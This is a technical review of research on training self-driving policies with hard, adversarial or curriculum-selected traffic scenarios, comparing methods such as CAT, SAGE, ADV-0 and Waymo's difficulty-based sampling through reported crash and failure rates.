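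Cornelisse and colleagues trained driving policies through self-play, varying the number of recorded starting situations, which include the road map and each vehicle's initial position and speed. With ten situations, a plain self-play policy caused a collision in 14% of tests among copies of itself and 25.2% of tests among replayed human drivers. With 50,000 situations, the rates fell to between 0.5% and 1% among copies and 2% among replayed human drivers. Every vehicle ran the same policy during training in both cases, so the drop in collisions came from more varied starting situations rather than more varied drivers.

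### One opponent's habits

If the hostile car in training always brakes one second after it cuts in, a policy can learn to rely on that timing instead of responding to the gap. It will then do well against that car and badly against one that brakes later. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* reports this sort of overfitting in policies trained against older attackers. It tests each policy in ordinary recorded traffic and against four attackers: a heuristic one, two learned ones (CAT and SAGE), and its own ADV-0. CAT uses a motion-prediction model to create dangerous paths for another car. The table shows crash rates, averaged over six reinforcement learning algorithms with five training runs each.

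| Training | Ordinary replay | Heuristic | CAT | SAGE | ADV-0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary replay | 20.9% | 31.0% | 36.8% | 33.9% | 37.4% |
| Heuristic attacker | 20.1% | 27.9% | 31.1% | 31.2% | 33.1% |
| CAT | 18.3% | 26.1% | 31.3% | 30.7% | 33.2% |
| ADV-0, attacker's model fixed | 16.7% | 23.9% | 29.9% | 27.0% | 31.7% |
| ADV-0, attacker's model updated | 15.9% | 21.7% | 27.1% | 26.3% | 28.9% |

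These averages show little sign of overfitting. A policy overfitted to one attacker should do particularly well against it, but the policies trained against the heuristic attacker crashed more often in that attacker's scenarios than the CAT-trained policies (27.9% compared with 26.1%). In CAT's scenarios, the two groups did equally well. ADV-0 with an updated attacker gave the best results everywhere, perhaps because the attacker kept changing as the policy improved.

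In the first column, policies trained on ordinary replay crashed most often even in ordinary replay, which is also evidence against the idea that hard training harms ordinary driving. But all of these policies still drove poorly, crashing in about one in six ordinary recordings or more. At that level, practice in avoiding attackers may improve skills needed in any traffic. A trade-off like the one between policies A and B could appear once policies make few easy mistakes.

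### Waymo's experiment on difficulty

*Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula* (Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2022) compared easy and hard training data at Waymo. The dataset contained more than 14,000 hours of driving, cut into over five million ten-second segments. In a random sample, the recording car was the only moving road user in about half the segments. In another quarter, other road users were moving but not necessarily close enough to affect the car.

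They first trained a *difficulty model* to predict whether a planner would cause a collision or near miss in a given segment. Waymo regularly simulates experimental planners on its recordings, so the group already had examples of such events. The model learned from 5,600 segments with a collision or near miss and 80,000 without. Its input was an embedding of each segment, made from overhead pictures as in BAMS. The examples came from several planners and regions so that its score would reflect the situation rather than one planner's weaknesses.

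The group sorted the training segments by score and divided them into ten equal parts. They then trained an imitation learner ten times on each of the different selections. Every policy in the table below used a tenth of the data, except those trained on all of it. The test consisted of 20,000 segments drawn evenly from the recordings, with 16 attempts at each. An attempt failed if the car collided with something, left the road or left the planned route. The figures after the ± signs are standard errors.

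| Training data | All failures | Collisions | Route failures | Distance covered, relative to the recorded drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 3.33% ± 0.20 | 1.46% ± 0.09 | 1.38% ± 0.13 | 81.2% ± 0.4 |
| Random tenth | 3.28% ± 0.13 | 1.50% ± 0.09 | 1.34% ± 0.06 | 81.1% ± 0.4 |
| Easiest tenth | 5.91% ± 0.13 | 4.15% ± 0.11 | 1.14% ± 0.05 | 81.9% ± 0.4 |
| Hardest tenth | 3.10% ± 0.10 | 1.23% ± 0.09 | 1.33% ± 0.06 | 78.0% ± 1.3 |
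| Even over difficulty scores | 3.07% ± 0.17 | 1.17% ± 0.08 | 1.35% ± 0.09 | 80.7% ± 0.7 |
| Gradual shift to hard | 2.92% ± 0.11 | 1.25% ± 0.04 | 1.19% ± 0.07 | 80.5% ± 0.4 |

Training only on easy segments had the largest effect. The resulting policies followed their routes best, but collided nearly three times as often as policies trained on a random tenth of the full dataset. Policies trained on that tenth did as well as those trained on the full dataset, which suggests that the other nine-tenths added little new information.

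The gains from hard data are smaller. The failure rate was 0.18 percentage points lower with the hardest tenth than with the random tenth, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.16, so chance could easily explain it. The gradual shift reduced failures by 0.36 points, about two standard errors. The evidence on collisions is stronger, since all three selections that favoured hard segments reduced collisions by more than two standard errors. The abstract reports that prioritising difficult segments raised route adherence by 14%, but this figure is the relative fall in route failures, from 1.38% to 1.19%. Adherence itself rose only from 98.6% to 98.8%.

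#### "Uniform" over scores, not scenarios

Despite its name, the fifth selection by Bronstein and colleagues, "Uniform-10%", strongly targeted difficult scenarios. They weighted each of the ten groups by the range of difficulty scores it covered. Most segments have low scores packed closely together, while the hardest group runs from 0.407 to 0.939. That group therefore supplied about 57% of the training data, and the easiest half of the recordings supplied about 10%.

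The random tenth isn't a uniform sample in this sense either, because it follows the frequencies in Waymo's recordings, which approximate the natural distribution. The experiment therefore compares natural sampling with targeted sampling and doesn't test uniform sampling.

#### Results by difficulty

When the group split the test segments by difficulty, they found the same pattern as with policy B. The policies trained on the hardest tenth, or evenly across difficulty scores, failed much less often than the baseline in the hardest test segments. In the easier groups they did no better than the baseline, and sometimes worse, and they did especially poorly at staying on the road and following the route. Unlike policy B, they didn't fail more often overall, because their gains in the hard segments made up for these losses.

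The gradual shift gave up some of the gain in hard segments but did well in easy ones. It began with equal weights for all ten groups and moved towards weights proportional to their average difficulty. At step $t$, the weight of group $k$ was

$$w_k(t) = (1 - \bar{d}_k)\,\alpha^t + \bar{d}_k,$$

where $\bar{d}_k$ is the group's average score and $\alpha = 0.999975$. By the halfway point of the 200,000 steps, the hardest group's share had risen from 10% to about 26%, and by the end it was about 35%. This is a much milder emphasis than the constant 57% in the "uniform" selection. The schedule's success may therefore come from the milder mix and not from the gradual change.

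An experiment in the appendix supports this explanation. Bronstein and colleagues trained on the hardest and easiest tenths together, without a schedule, and got a failure rate of 2.94% ± 0.12, almost the same as with the gradual shift. The mixture used twice as much data, but the random tenth and the full dataset gave similar results, which suggests that quantity alone made little difference. Training on only the hardest 1% gave a failure rate of 3.66% ± 0.13, worse than training on the random tenth.

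#### Reweighted training

In the appendix, Bronstein and colleagues also tested importance weights, which correct the training loss for the sampler's emphasis. Every 1,000 steps, they measured the policy's average loss $\bar{L}_i$ in each group and set the sampling shares in proportion to $\exp(\gamma \bar{L}_i)$. Here $\gamma$ sets the strength of the emphasis and isn't the discount on rewards. They then multiplied the loss for each segment by $(0.1/q_i)^\beta$, where $q_i$ is its group's share. Setting $\beta = 0$ applies no correction, while $\beta = 1$ restores the average loss over natural driving. The table gives failure rates from six to ten training runs per setting.

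| Correction | Mild emphasis ($\gamma = 0.1$) | Strong emphasis ($\gamma = 1$) |
|---|---|---|
| None ($\beta = 0$) | 2.99% ± 0.05 | 2.88% ± 0.08 |
| Partial ($\beta = 0.5$) | 3.15% ± 0.20 | 3.36% ± 0.20 |
| Full ($\beta = 1$) | 3.28% ± 0.14 | 3.93% ± 0.25 |

Full correction removed the benefit of mild emphasis and turned strong emphasis into a disadvantage. One reason is noise. With strong emphasis, at least 75% of the samples soon came from the hardest group. If the other groups shared the remaining 25% equally, the hardest group would contribute only a tenth of the total loss after correction, and the few easy samples would contribute the rest. A batch would then be about as noisy as an evenly weighted batch a third of its size.

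The uncorrected policies did better on natural driving even though they trained on a different distribution. This is possible because the test measures the failure rate, while the imitation loss measures how closely a policy matches recorded driving, including tiny adjustments on empty roads that have no effect on safety. Giving hard segments extra weight can bring the training objective closer to the failure rate.

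Bronstein and colleagues also tried nine settings of *distributionally robust optimisation*, which gives extra weight to groups with high losses to protect against the worst cases. Failure rates ranged from 2.83% ± 0.10, the lowest in the study, to 5.14% ± 0.20. The lowest rate is biased slightly low because it is the best of many settings on the same test. The wide range shows that reweighting can do more harm than the bias it is meant to correct.

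### When the set is too hard

*Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022) continued this work with policies trained on all the data, the hardest 10% or the hardest 1%. It compares plain imitation with a method that adds reinforcement learning. Three training runs for each combination gave these average failure rates:

| Method and training data | Hardest 1% of tests | Hardest 10% | All tests | Distance covered, relative to the recorded drive |
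|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, all data | 9.7% | 6.7% | 4.4% | 99% |
| Imitation, hardest 10% | 5.8% | 3.5% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Imitation, hardest 1% | 7.7% | 7.8% | 6.9% | 94% |
| With reinforcement, all data | 3.7% | 2.9% | 3.4% | 95% |
| With reinforcement, hardest 10% | 2.6% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 88% |
| With reinforcement, hardest 1% | 3.6% | 3.0% | 3.4% | 75% |

The agent trained on the narrowest set did worse than the one trained on the hardest 10%, even in the hardest 1% of tests, where it should have had an advantage. Its training set was also the smallest, with 40,000 segments against 400,000, so the table doesn't show whether the cause was a lack of variety or a lack of data.

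With reinforcement learning, training on only the hardest 1% of scenarios gave almost the same failure rate as training on all of them, but the policy covered only 75% of the recorded distance on average, an uncertain figure with a standard deviation of 17 points. A car that hangs back has fewer chances to collide, so a policy can have a low failure rate even when it makes poor progress. The paper also found that a small reward for progress made the policy cover more distance with little loss of safety, so changing the training data is not the only remedy.

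### Narrow behaviour

A policy can also learn too little because it tries too few actions. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Devil is in Narrow Policy*, studied this in driving policies built on models that process both images and text. Developers usually train these policies first by imitation, then by reinforcement learning. After the imitation stage, one policy produced nearly identical four-second paths in eight attempts at the same situation, with end points 0.20 m apart on average.

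This is a problem for GRPO, a common algorithm for the second stage. GRPO runs the policy several times in one scenario and compares each reward $R_i$ with the group's mean $\mu_R$ and standard deviation $\sigma_R$:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu_R}{\sigma_R + \xi},$$

where $\xi$ is a small constant. The algorithm makes actions with a positive $A_i$ more likely. If all the attempts earn the same reward, every $A_i$ is zero and the scenario teaches the policy nothing.

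Chen and colleagues therefore choose scenarios in which the policy's results vary. They run the current policy many times in each one, estimate its chance of success $p$, and calculate the probability that all $G$ attempts in a training group will have the same outcome:

$$p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

For eight attempts, this is 0.8% when $p$ is 0.5, 43% when it is 0.9 and 92% when it is 0.99. They keep scenarios where the probability is low, drop those with erratic rewards, and repeat the selection as the policy changes.

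On Navsim, a benchmark with a maximum score of 100, the policy scored 87.6 after imitation. Reinforcement learning raised this to 89.6 with one round of selection and to 90.1 with three. When Chen and colleagues selected scenarios by human-judged difficulty, the score fell to 35.2. The policy still made rapid progress, but it stayed within the drivable area in only 44% of cases.

Random selection and the full training set led to a similar collapse, so that result isn't evidence against difficult scenarios in particular. Zero values of $A_i$ can't fully explain the collapse, since a policy that gets no signal should stay as it was. Perhaps the cause is the division by $\sigma_R$, which can turn tiny differences in reward into large updates. The finding applies to this training method, and other algorithms may handle uniform groups much better.

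More varied data didn't automatically help. Chen and colleagues expanded the imitation data from about 103,000 to 142,000 examples by generating alternative safe paths, and the score fell slightly, from 85.6 to 85.2. When they rescaled the predicted positions so that distant ones no longer dominated the loss, the same expansion raised the score from 86.9 to 87.6.

### Selecting for variety

Some methods select for variety in the scenarios themselves. In *EasyChauffeur*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2024) compute an embedding of each recorded scenario, reduce the embeddings to a few dimensions and group them into $K$ clusters. They then train on the scenario nearest each cluster's centre. A thousand drives along empty roads might fall into only a few clusters, and so supply only a few training scenarios. Xiao and colleagues report that this selection significantly improved reinforcement learning.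 Like Bronstein and colleagues, they also found that imitation learning worked about as well with 10% of the data as with all of it.

Clustering can still miss the rarest situations, because the method starts from a random subset to save computation, and that subset may contain none of them. Choosing the scenario nearest each cluster's centre also favours typical scenarios over unusual ones.

Other teams choose training scenarios that add variety and target known weaknesses. *AXE* (2026), a report from a driving competition, describes how a team added 1,400 clips to an initial set of about 2,000. The team looked for under-represented manoeuvres, scenes that resembled the policy's failures, and scenes whose embeddings were far from the existing data. Fu (2025), in *MindDrive*, used only 44 routes for reinforcement learning, but compared the driving skills they required, such as merging and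 giving way, with those in the test routes, though this check covers only the skills that someone listed.

### Can mixing remove the harm?

Supporters of targeted training reply that developers don't have to train an agent on hard scenarios alone. They can keep some easy scenarios in every batch, reweight the losses or change the mix over time.

There is fairly good evidence for mixing hard scenarios with easy or normal ones in training. At Waymo, training on the hardest and easiest tenths of the data gave better results in easy segments than training on the hardest tenth alone. *VILTA* (2026) uses a vision-language model to create challenging traffic and alternates these scenarios with normal ones. Its policy performed about as well as the best rivals in normal traffic, although it was 5.1% less efficient than the leading one. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) reports a larger benefit.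 With training on ordinary replay alone, the crash rate was 18.65% in normal traffic and 40.31% against attackers. An adaptive mix of hard scenarios reduced these rates to 11.80% and 31.37%.

Showing that a training schedule prevents forgetting requires testing the same policy on ordinary traffic before and after the hard training. A good final score isn't enough. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025), the source of SAGE, cites its policy's good performance in ordinary recorded traffic as evidence that its curriculum prevents forgetting. The policy completed 77% of its routes there, compared with 67% for a policy trained with CAT, but the collision rates of 16% and 18% were too close to separate.

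The order of the schedule may also matter. A schedule that moves from easy to hard makes ordinary driving rarest at the end, when little training remains to undo any harm this does. *Lamarck's Driving School* tested a different order, taken from its evolutionary search, with six stages that emphasised dense traffic, smooth control, fast interactions, road layout, safe distances and finally calm driving. With 300,000 training steps and five runs for each method, this schedule scored 82.7 out of 100, compared with 80.1 for CAT, 79.8 for an easy-to-hard curriculum and 78.6 for ordinary replay.

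The overall gain is larger than random variation between runs would suggest, but the schedule didn't clearly reduce collisions in the second of the two test datasets. Finding the schedule took 3 million training steps, ten times as many as one training run. The extra computation is worthwhile only if developers can reuse the schedule for other policies.

Mixing in easy scenarios doesn't make the hard ones more varied. In the cut-in example, suppose half of each batch comes from uniform sampling and half is short-gap collisions from a Bayesian search. The policy keeps practising ordinary cut-ins, but the 60-metre fault appears in only 0.2% of episodes, half as often as under uniform sampling alone. More easy driving won't help the policy handle this fault, so the developer would have to find it and add it to the hard half of the mix.

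### Training under one sampler and testing under all

A direct way to measure the harm from narrow training is to train a separate policy with each sampler and test every policy on scenarios from all of them. The samplers should include natural sampling, uniform sampling over stated parameter ranges, Bayesian optimisation and a mixture of these. Each policy should get the same total computing time, including the runs used to search for its training scenarios. The search should also be repeated from scratch against each finished policy, because scenarios tailored to one policy are often easier for another.

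If the policy trained with Bayesian optimisation did best only on scenarios from that search, it would have learned too narrowly. The targeted training would have been worthwhile if the policy also failed least often in natural traffic. The experimenters should report easy and hard natural scenarios separately, as Bronstein and colleagues did, and include how far each policy drove so that overcautious policies don't look safe.

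The ADV-0 comparison is set up the right way, but it doesn't include uniform sampling or Bayesian optimisation. Zhang and colleagues ran a smaller version with two training sets of about 800 scenarios each. One contained free-flowing traffic with randomly chosen densities and driving styles, and the other variations of their 24 designed situations. Training on the designed situations reduced the collision rate from 17.7% to 2.6% in tests of the same kind, and from 19.8% to 8.9% in free-flowing traffic.

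That policy also covered less distance in free-flowing traffic (172 m instead of 229 m), which may explain part of the reduction. But a second learner had about half as many collisions in that traffic while covering more distance. The designed set was targeted but not narrow, because each of its 24 types had many random variations. The results therefore support combining careful design with variety, but provide little evidence about a search that keeps finding one kind of failure.

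A decisive test would need far more training runs than these studies used. About 5,600 natural test scenarios per policy are enough to distinguish policy A's 0.545% failure rate from policy B's 1.01%, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. But repeated training with the same sampler produces policies of different quality, and more test scenarios don't remove that variation. If runs varied as much as in Waymo's experiment, it would take about 65 training runs of each kind, instead of the ten used, to confirm the 0.18-point advantage of training on the hardest tenth over training on a random tenth.

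## Which hard scenarios are worth training on?

A developer who reserves part of the training for hard scenarios can waste some of it by choosing those with the lowest scores, which a standard Bayesian search is designed to find. The ego vehicle may have had no way to prevent the crash, or the other driver may have behaved as no real driver does. In other cases, a better policy would have coped, but the current one is too weak ever to succeed, so it never learns which actions work.

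### Severity, regret and learnability

Suppose a reinforcement learner faces the earlier cut-in with a closing speed of 10 m/s. It varies its actions as it explores, so we assume its reaction time is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.25 and 0.5 s. It can brake but not swerve, so if it reacts after $t$ seconds, it needs a gap of $10t + 8.3$ m to avoid a collision. Let $p$ be its chance of avoiding one.

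At a gap of 5 m, $p$ is 0, because braking alone takes 8.3 m. At 12 m, the car escapes if it reacts within 0.37 s, so $p$ is 0.47. At 80 m, it always escapes. At 61 m, it always crashes because of the 60-metre fault, although a policy that kept track of the other car would have more than 45 m to spare.

*Failure severity* measures how badly the policy fails. With $m$ for the margin, one version is the average shortfall in metres:

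$$\mathrm{Severity}(x, \pi) = \mathbb{E}[\max(0, -m)].$$

*Regret* is the gap between the best reward that any policy could earn in the scenario and the reward that the current policy earns:

$$\mathrm{Regret}(x, \pi) = \max_{\pi'} R(x, \pi') - R(x, \pi).$$

*Learnability* is the chance of success multiplied by the chance of failure:

$$\mathrm{Learnability}(x, \pi) = p(1-p).$$

It is highest, at 0.25, when the policy succeeds half the time. The regret column below uses a reward of 1 for avoiding a collision and 0 for a crash.

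| Cut-in | Chance of success | Severity | Regret | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m, unavoidable | 0 | 7.1 m | 0 | 0 |
| 12 m, borderline | 0.47 | 0.4 m | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| 80 m, easy | 1 | 0 m | 0 | 0 |
| 61 m, 60-metre fault | 0 | 5.0 m | 1 | 0 |

Ranking by severity selects the unavoidable cut-in at 5 m, while ranking by learnability selects 12 m and ranking by regret selects 61 m.

A simple model of learning leads to the formula for learnability. Suppose that training changes a single number $\theta$, the log-odds of success, so that $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. Then

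$$\frac{dp}{d\theta} = p(1-p),$$

and a small step in $\theta$ raises the success rate 25 times as much at $p = 0.5$ as at $p = 0.01$. A real policy has thousands of parameters and no such dial, so the formula is only a rough guide to how fast it will improve.

The 61 m cut-in shows why researchers disagree about regret and learnability. It is the most serious fault that training could fix, but a reinforcement learner that always crashes there has no success to reinforce. An imitation learner can still learn from it, because an expert demonstrates the right action. KING used such demonstrations to train on collisions that its original policy never avoided. So regret seems the better target for imitation learning.

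The policy can learn even from the unavoidable cut-in if the reward includes a penalty that depends on impact speed. Reacting after 0.25 s instead of 0.5 s, for example, reduces the impact speed from 10 m/s to 8.4 m/s.

Regret is also hard to calculate, because nobody knows the best achievable reward in a complicated scenario. Researchers often substitute an estimate, such as the highest reward the policy has earned there so far. At 61 m that would be the reward for a crash, so the estimated regret would be zero.

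### An attacker that follows the policy

Most of the newer studies compare themselves with CAT, the closed-loop adversarial training method from 2023. In each recorded scene, its motion-prediction model proposes several paths for one nearby car. As *From Attacks to Curricula* sets out the method, CAT chooses the path $\tau_{\text{adv}}$ that maximises a product of three probabilities:

$$P(\tau_{\text{adv}} \mid h)\; P(\tau_{\text{ego}} \mid \tau_{\text{adv}}, h, \pi)\; P(\text{collision} \mid \tau_{\text{ego}}, \tau_{\text{adv}}),$$

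where $h$ is the recorded start of the scene and $\tau_{\text{ego}}$ is the ego vehicle's path. The factors cover how natural the other car's path is, where the current policy is likely to drive, and whether the two paths collide. CAT estimates the ego vehicle's path from its recent runs in the same scene. Once the policy has learned to avoid one attack, a different path can come out on top.

This keeps the scenarios up to date, but the product has no term for whether the ego vehicle could avoid the collision. Suppose one path has a probability of 0.05 and makes a collision certain, while another has a probability of 0.09 and causes a collision half the time. If the ego vehicle's path is treated as fixed, the products are 0.05 and 0.045, so CAT picks the first path.

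### Checking that an escape exists

STRIVE, which Rempe, Philion and colleagues introduced in 2022, includes a test of whether a crash could have been avoided. It uses a learned traffic model to alter the paths in a recorded scene until another car hits the ego vehicle. It then holds the other cars' paths fixed and searches for a path that would have kept the ego vehicle safe. If it finds none, it discards the scenario. The search can miss an escape that existed, so the filter may discard some useful scenarios.

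AdvSim's filter is stricter in one respect, because it is based on the human driver's recorded route and removes every case where that driver would have had to react differently.

AlignADV, the method in *From Attacks to Curricula*, changes the generator itself. A rule-based expert drives through each proposed scenario, and the scenario counts as solvable if the expert avoids a collision and completes at least 85% of the route. AlignADV then uses pairs of paths, one that the expert survived and one that it didn't, to adjust the generator so that the survivable path becomes more likely.

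Before this training, 606 of the proposed paths (about 4%) were unsolvable by the expert's standard, and afterwards only 20 were. The scenarios stayed dangerous, with an average minimum time to collision of 0.58 s before and after. The initial 4% probably understates the problem for CAT, which looks for the path most likely to cause a crash instead of picking one at random.

The expert's result is an imperfect test of whether a scenario can be solved. The expert has the exact future path of every other car, so it can start braking before a cut-in begins, when a real policy would have no reason to. It can therefore pass scenarios in which any car without this information would crash. But it responds to threats from the front or side only by braking, so it may fail scenarios that a driver could solve by steering round the other car.

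Training on solvable attacks gave modestly better policies than training on CAT's attacks. The crash rate fell from 16.0% to 14.8% in ordinary traffic and from 35.8% to 33.3% in adversarial traffic. The difference in ordinary traffic is about one crash in the 98 test scenarios, well within the variation between training runs. The result in adversarial traffic is a little stronger.

### Realistic attackers

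A scenario can be solvable and still teach the wrong habits if the other driver does something that never happens on roads. SAGE, from *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, tries to balance danger against realism. It gives each path $\tau$ that respects the road layout the score

$$w_{\text{adv}}\, R_{\text{adv}}(\tau) - w_{\text{real}}\, P_{\text{real}}(\tau),$$

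where $R_{\text{adv}}$ rewards danger to the ego vehicle and $P_{\text{real}}$ penalises violent acceleration, spinning on the spot and similar behaviour. It ranks paths that leave the road or cross solid lines below all others, whatever their score.

The group trained one generator mainly for danger and one mainly for realism, then averaged their network weights:

$$\theta(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{real}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{adv}}.$$

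Raising $\lambda$ makes the attacks more aggressive without further training the generator. While a driving policy learns, SAGE gradually increases $\lambda$ and raises the share of episodes with attacks from 10% at the start to 90% by the halfway point.

At its most aggressive, SAGE caused collisions in 76% of scenes against a car replaying its recorded route, compared with 95% for CAT. SAGE's paths crossed lines far less often, with a penalty of 1.1 against CAT's 9.1, but it was trained to avoid such crossings. Its advantage is less clear on measures outside its training objective. Its speeds and accelerations differed more from recorded traffic than CAT's did, although its turning rates were closer.

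SAGE also has no solvability test, and its reward can favour unavoidable crashes because it is higher for earlier collisions, which leave the ego vehicle less time to react. A collision at time $t$ in a run of length $T$ earns $10(1 - t/T)$, so in an eight-second run a crash after one second earns 8.75 and a crash after six seconds earns 2.5.

The driving policies trained with SAGE still did well. The table shows how often policies trained with each method collided when facing different attackers.

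| Training | SAGE attacks | CAT attacks | Rule-based attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 44% | 45% | 46% |
| Rule-based attacker | 33% | 35% | 29% |
| CAT | 37% | 30% | 39% |
| SAGE | 31% | 31% | 33% |

Against each attacker, the policy trained with that attacker had the lowest collision rate, which suggests some of the overfitting that was hard to see in the ADV-0 averages. The policy trained with SAGE came a close second against the other two attackers and completed the largest share of its routes against all three. The policy trained with the rule-based attacker had a low collision rate in every test, but completed only 50% of its route against SAGE, compared with 69% for the policy trained with SAGE.

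In ordinary traffic, SAGE's policy earned more reward than CAT's, but their collision rates (0.16 ± 0.05 and 0.18 ± 0.05) differed by only one or two collisions in the 70 test scenes.

#### Learning from real crashes

In *RCG*, Stoler, Yang and colleagues (2025) use real accidents as a guide to how dangerous drivers behave. They started with about 1,000 surveillance videos, removed poor recordings and unavoidable collisions, and extracted the movements of 385 road users from the remaining crash scenes, of which there were about 144. Because this was too little data to train a model from scratch, they first trained an embedding on a large set of ordinary driving, with labels for safe, neutral and unsafe behaviour, and then refined it on the crashes.

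To build an attack, their method takes 32 possible paths for another car and keeps the six that come closest to the ego vehicle's earlier routes. From these it chooses the path whose embedding lies nearest to known unsafe behaviour. The distance is

$$d = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathrm{dist}_{\mathrm{KNN}}\bigl(v^{(k)}, V_{\text{unsafe}}\bigr),$$

where $v^{(k)}$ is the path's embedding when paired with the ego vehicle's $k$th earlier run, and the distance is an average over its nearest neighbours in the unsafe set $V_{\text{unsafe}}$. The group used this rule to replace the selection step in CAT and in SEAL, a related method whose hostile car can react during the run.

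The first four columns of figures below are success rates. The last two are averages over the group's seven test settings, five of which had attackers.

| Training | Ordinary traffic | Hard recorded traffic | CAT attacks | SEAL attacks | Crashes | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacker | 49.8% | 29.0% | 31.5% | 31.2% | 39.0% | 24.9% |
| CAT | 50.5% | 29.5% | 33.0% | 32.0% | 28.5% | 34.7% |
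| CAT, crash-grounded | 52.2% | 33.2% | 38.2% | 35.8% | 28.6% | 31.0% |
| SEAL | 54.5% | 36.5% | 34.0% | 35.8% | 31.3% | 28.9% |
| SEAL, crash-grounded | 55.5% | 36.5% | 38.0% | 38.2% | 30.7% | 26.5% |

Stoler and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 9.2%, which amounts to 3.6 percentage points for CAT and 3.0 for SEAL. The gains in ordinary traffic are under two points, too small to trust given four training runs per method and standard deviations of about four to six points.

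The last two columns show that training against CAT's attacks cut crashes by about ten points compared with training without an attacker, but the policy also left the road about ten points more often. The crash-grounded versions crashed about as often as the originals but left the road less, so most of their advantage comes from staying on the road.

They may have improved because the attacks were milder rather than more realistic. A car that replayed the human's route got through 49% of the crash-grounded CAT scenarios, compared with 18% of the ordinary ones. But mildness probably doesn't explain all of the improvement. With SEAL, refining the embedding on real crashes raised the average success rate from 38.4% to 42.8%, while the rest of the selection rule stayed the same.

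### Keeping pace with the learner

In *DR2L*, Niu, Hu and colleagues (2021) used a simpler way to avoid scenarios that are far too hard. They began with domain randomisation and widened the parameter ranges as the policy improved. Their policy drove among eight other cars on a simulated five-lane highway, and the adjustable parameters were the cars' starting speeds.

In about half the samples, the method sets one parameter to an end of its range and draws the others uniformly. After ten results at an upper end $\phi^H$, it compares their average $\bar{r}$ with two thresholds:

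$$\phi^H \leftarrow \begin{cases} \phi^H + \Delta & \text{if } \bar{r} > r_{\text{high}}, \\ \phi^H - \Delta/2 & \text{if } \bar{r} < r_{\text{low}}. \end{cases}$$

The lower end moves in the same way, with the signs reversed. With a step $\Delta$ of 0.5 m/s, an upper limit of 20 m/s would rise to 20.5 after good results, then fall back to 20.25 if the policy performed poorly. The smaller backward step helps the limit settle near the hardest speed the policy can handle. The thresholds also adjust to the results, so developers have less to tune by hand.

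In the cut-in example, suppose a simplified version of this rule keeps lowering the smallest gap as long as the car passes at least 80% of the runs at that gap. With a reaction time of 0.5 s, the rule stops at about 9.3 m, so the hopeless cut-ins at 5 m are never used in training. If the policy learns to react in 0.25 s, the smallest gap falls to about 7.3 m. The rule makes no adjustments inside the range, so the fault at 60 m remains as rare as under uniform sampling.

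Niu and colleagues report better safety and efficiency, but in a much simpler setting than recorded city traffic. Like VerifAI's bandit sampler, their method treats each parameter separately, so it can't single out dangerous combinations.

#### Predicting success before the run

AlignADV instead estimates the policy's chance of success in each individual scenario. It takes 20 moments from an earlier run and computes what the current policy would do in each. A neural network then predicts the success probability $\hat{p}$ from these actions, estimates of how well they would turn out, and a fingerprint of the policy, which consists of its actions in 149 standard situations.

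The network classified 72.9% of outcomes correctly. In the 10% of cases where it was most confident of a failure, it was right 88.5% of the time. Removing the fingerprint barely lowered overall accuracy, to 72.8%.

AlignADV then samples scenarios in proportion to $1-\hat{p}$, not $\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})$. This favours the scenarios with the highest failure rates, but only among those that pass the solvability filter. If all of these have a solution and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the best achievable reward is 1, so $1-p$ is exactly the regret.

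The choice of formula can matter a lot. Suppose a library contains 100 solvable scenarios, of which 10 are very hard, 10 are borderline and 80 are easy.

| Scenarios | Chance of success | Share of training with $1-p$ | Share of training with $p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 | 52% | 3% |
| 10 | 0.50 | 27% | 38% |
| 80 | 0.95 | 21% | 58% |

Weighting scenarios by $1-p$ puts over half the training on those where the policy succeeds once in 50 attempts. Weighting them by $p(1-p)$ puts most of the training on easy scenarios, because there are so many of them. A developer can avoid this by training only on the scenarios with the highest learnability.

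The AlignADV group compared its sampler with three others, all using the solvable attacks. The ± figures are standard deviations across training runs.

| How the sampler chose scenarios | Crashes, ordinary traffic | Crashes, adversarial traffic |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 14.8% ± 2.6 | 33.3% ± 1.3 |
| By fixed measures of complexity and risk | 14.7% ± 2.3 | 35.5% ± 4.4 |
| By the policy's past results | 14.9% ± 1.1 | 35.0% ± 1.9 |
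| By predicted success | 11.8% ± 1.8 | 31.4% ± 3.5 |

Choosing scenarios by predicted success rather than at random reduced the crash rate in ordinary traffic by three percentage points. The improvement in adversarial traffic was too small to distinguish from chance. The full method also brought the crash rate in ordinary traffic below 16% after about 564,000 training steps, while CAT needed 950,000. The 564,000 steps don't include the preparation, which involved thousands of expert runs and further simulations with policies saved at different stages of training.

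### Judging a scenario by the policy it produces

Developers want training scenarios that improve the policy, but severity, regret and learnability measure that improvement only indirectly. *Lamarck's Driving School* measures it directly, as fingerprint policy optimisation does. At each of 12 stages, its evolutionary search trains policies on ten mixtures of scenarios, tests the policies, and carries the best policies and mixtures forward.

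The test score combines results on two sets of recorded traffic, from Waymo ($W$) and nuScenes ($N$):

$$F = 40 + 0.36S_W - 0.15C_W - 0.09O_W + 0.24S_N - 0.10C_N - 0.06O_N.$$

Here $S$ is the percentage of successful runs, $C$ the percentage with a collision and $O$ the percentage in which the car left the road. The search uses a separate check to reject mixtures that break physical limits or contain impossible tasks.

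The six-stage schedule found by the search had the best overall score in the comparison described earlier. Its results on the individual components, each averaged over five training runs, were more mixed.

| Training | Success, Waymo | Collisions, Waymo | Success, nuScenes | Collisions, nuScenes | Left the road, nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic | 79.6% | 18.2% | 65.5% | 22.2% | 9.4% |
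| Easy to hard | 81.0% | 15.2% | 66.5% | 22.9% | 9.2% |
| CAT | 81.6% | 16.2% | 66.5% | 20.0% | 10.6% |
| Evolved schedule | 85.4% | 13.2% | 69.2% | 21.9% | 5.3% |

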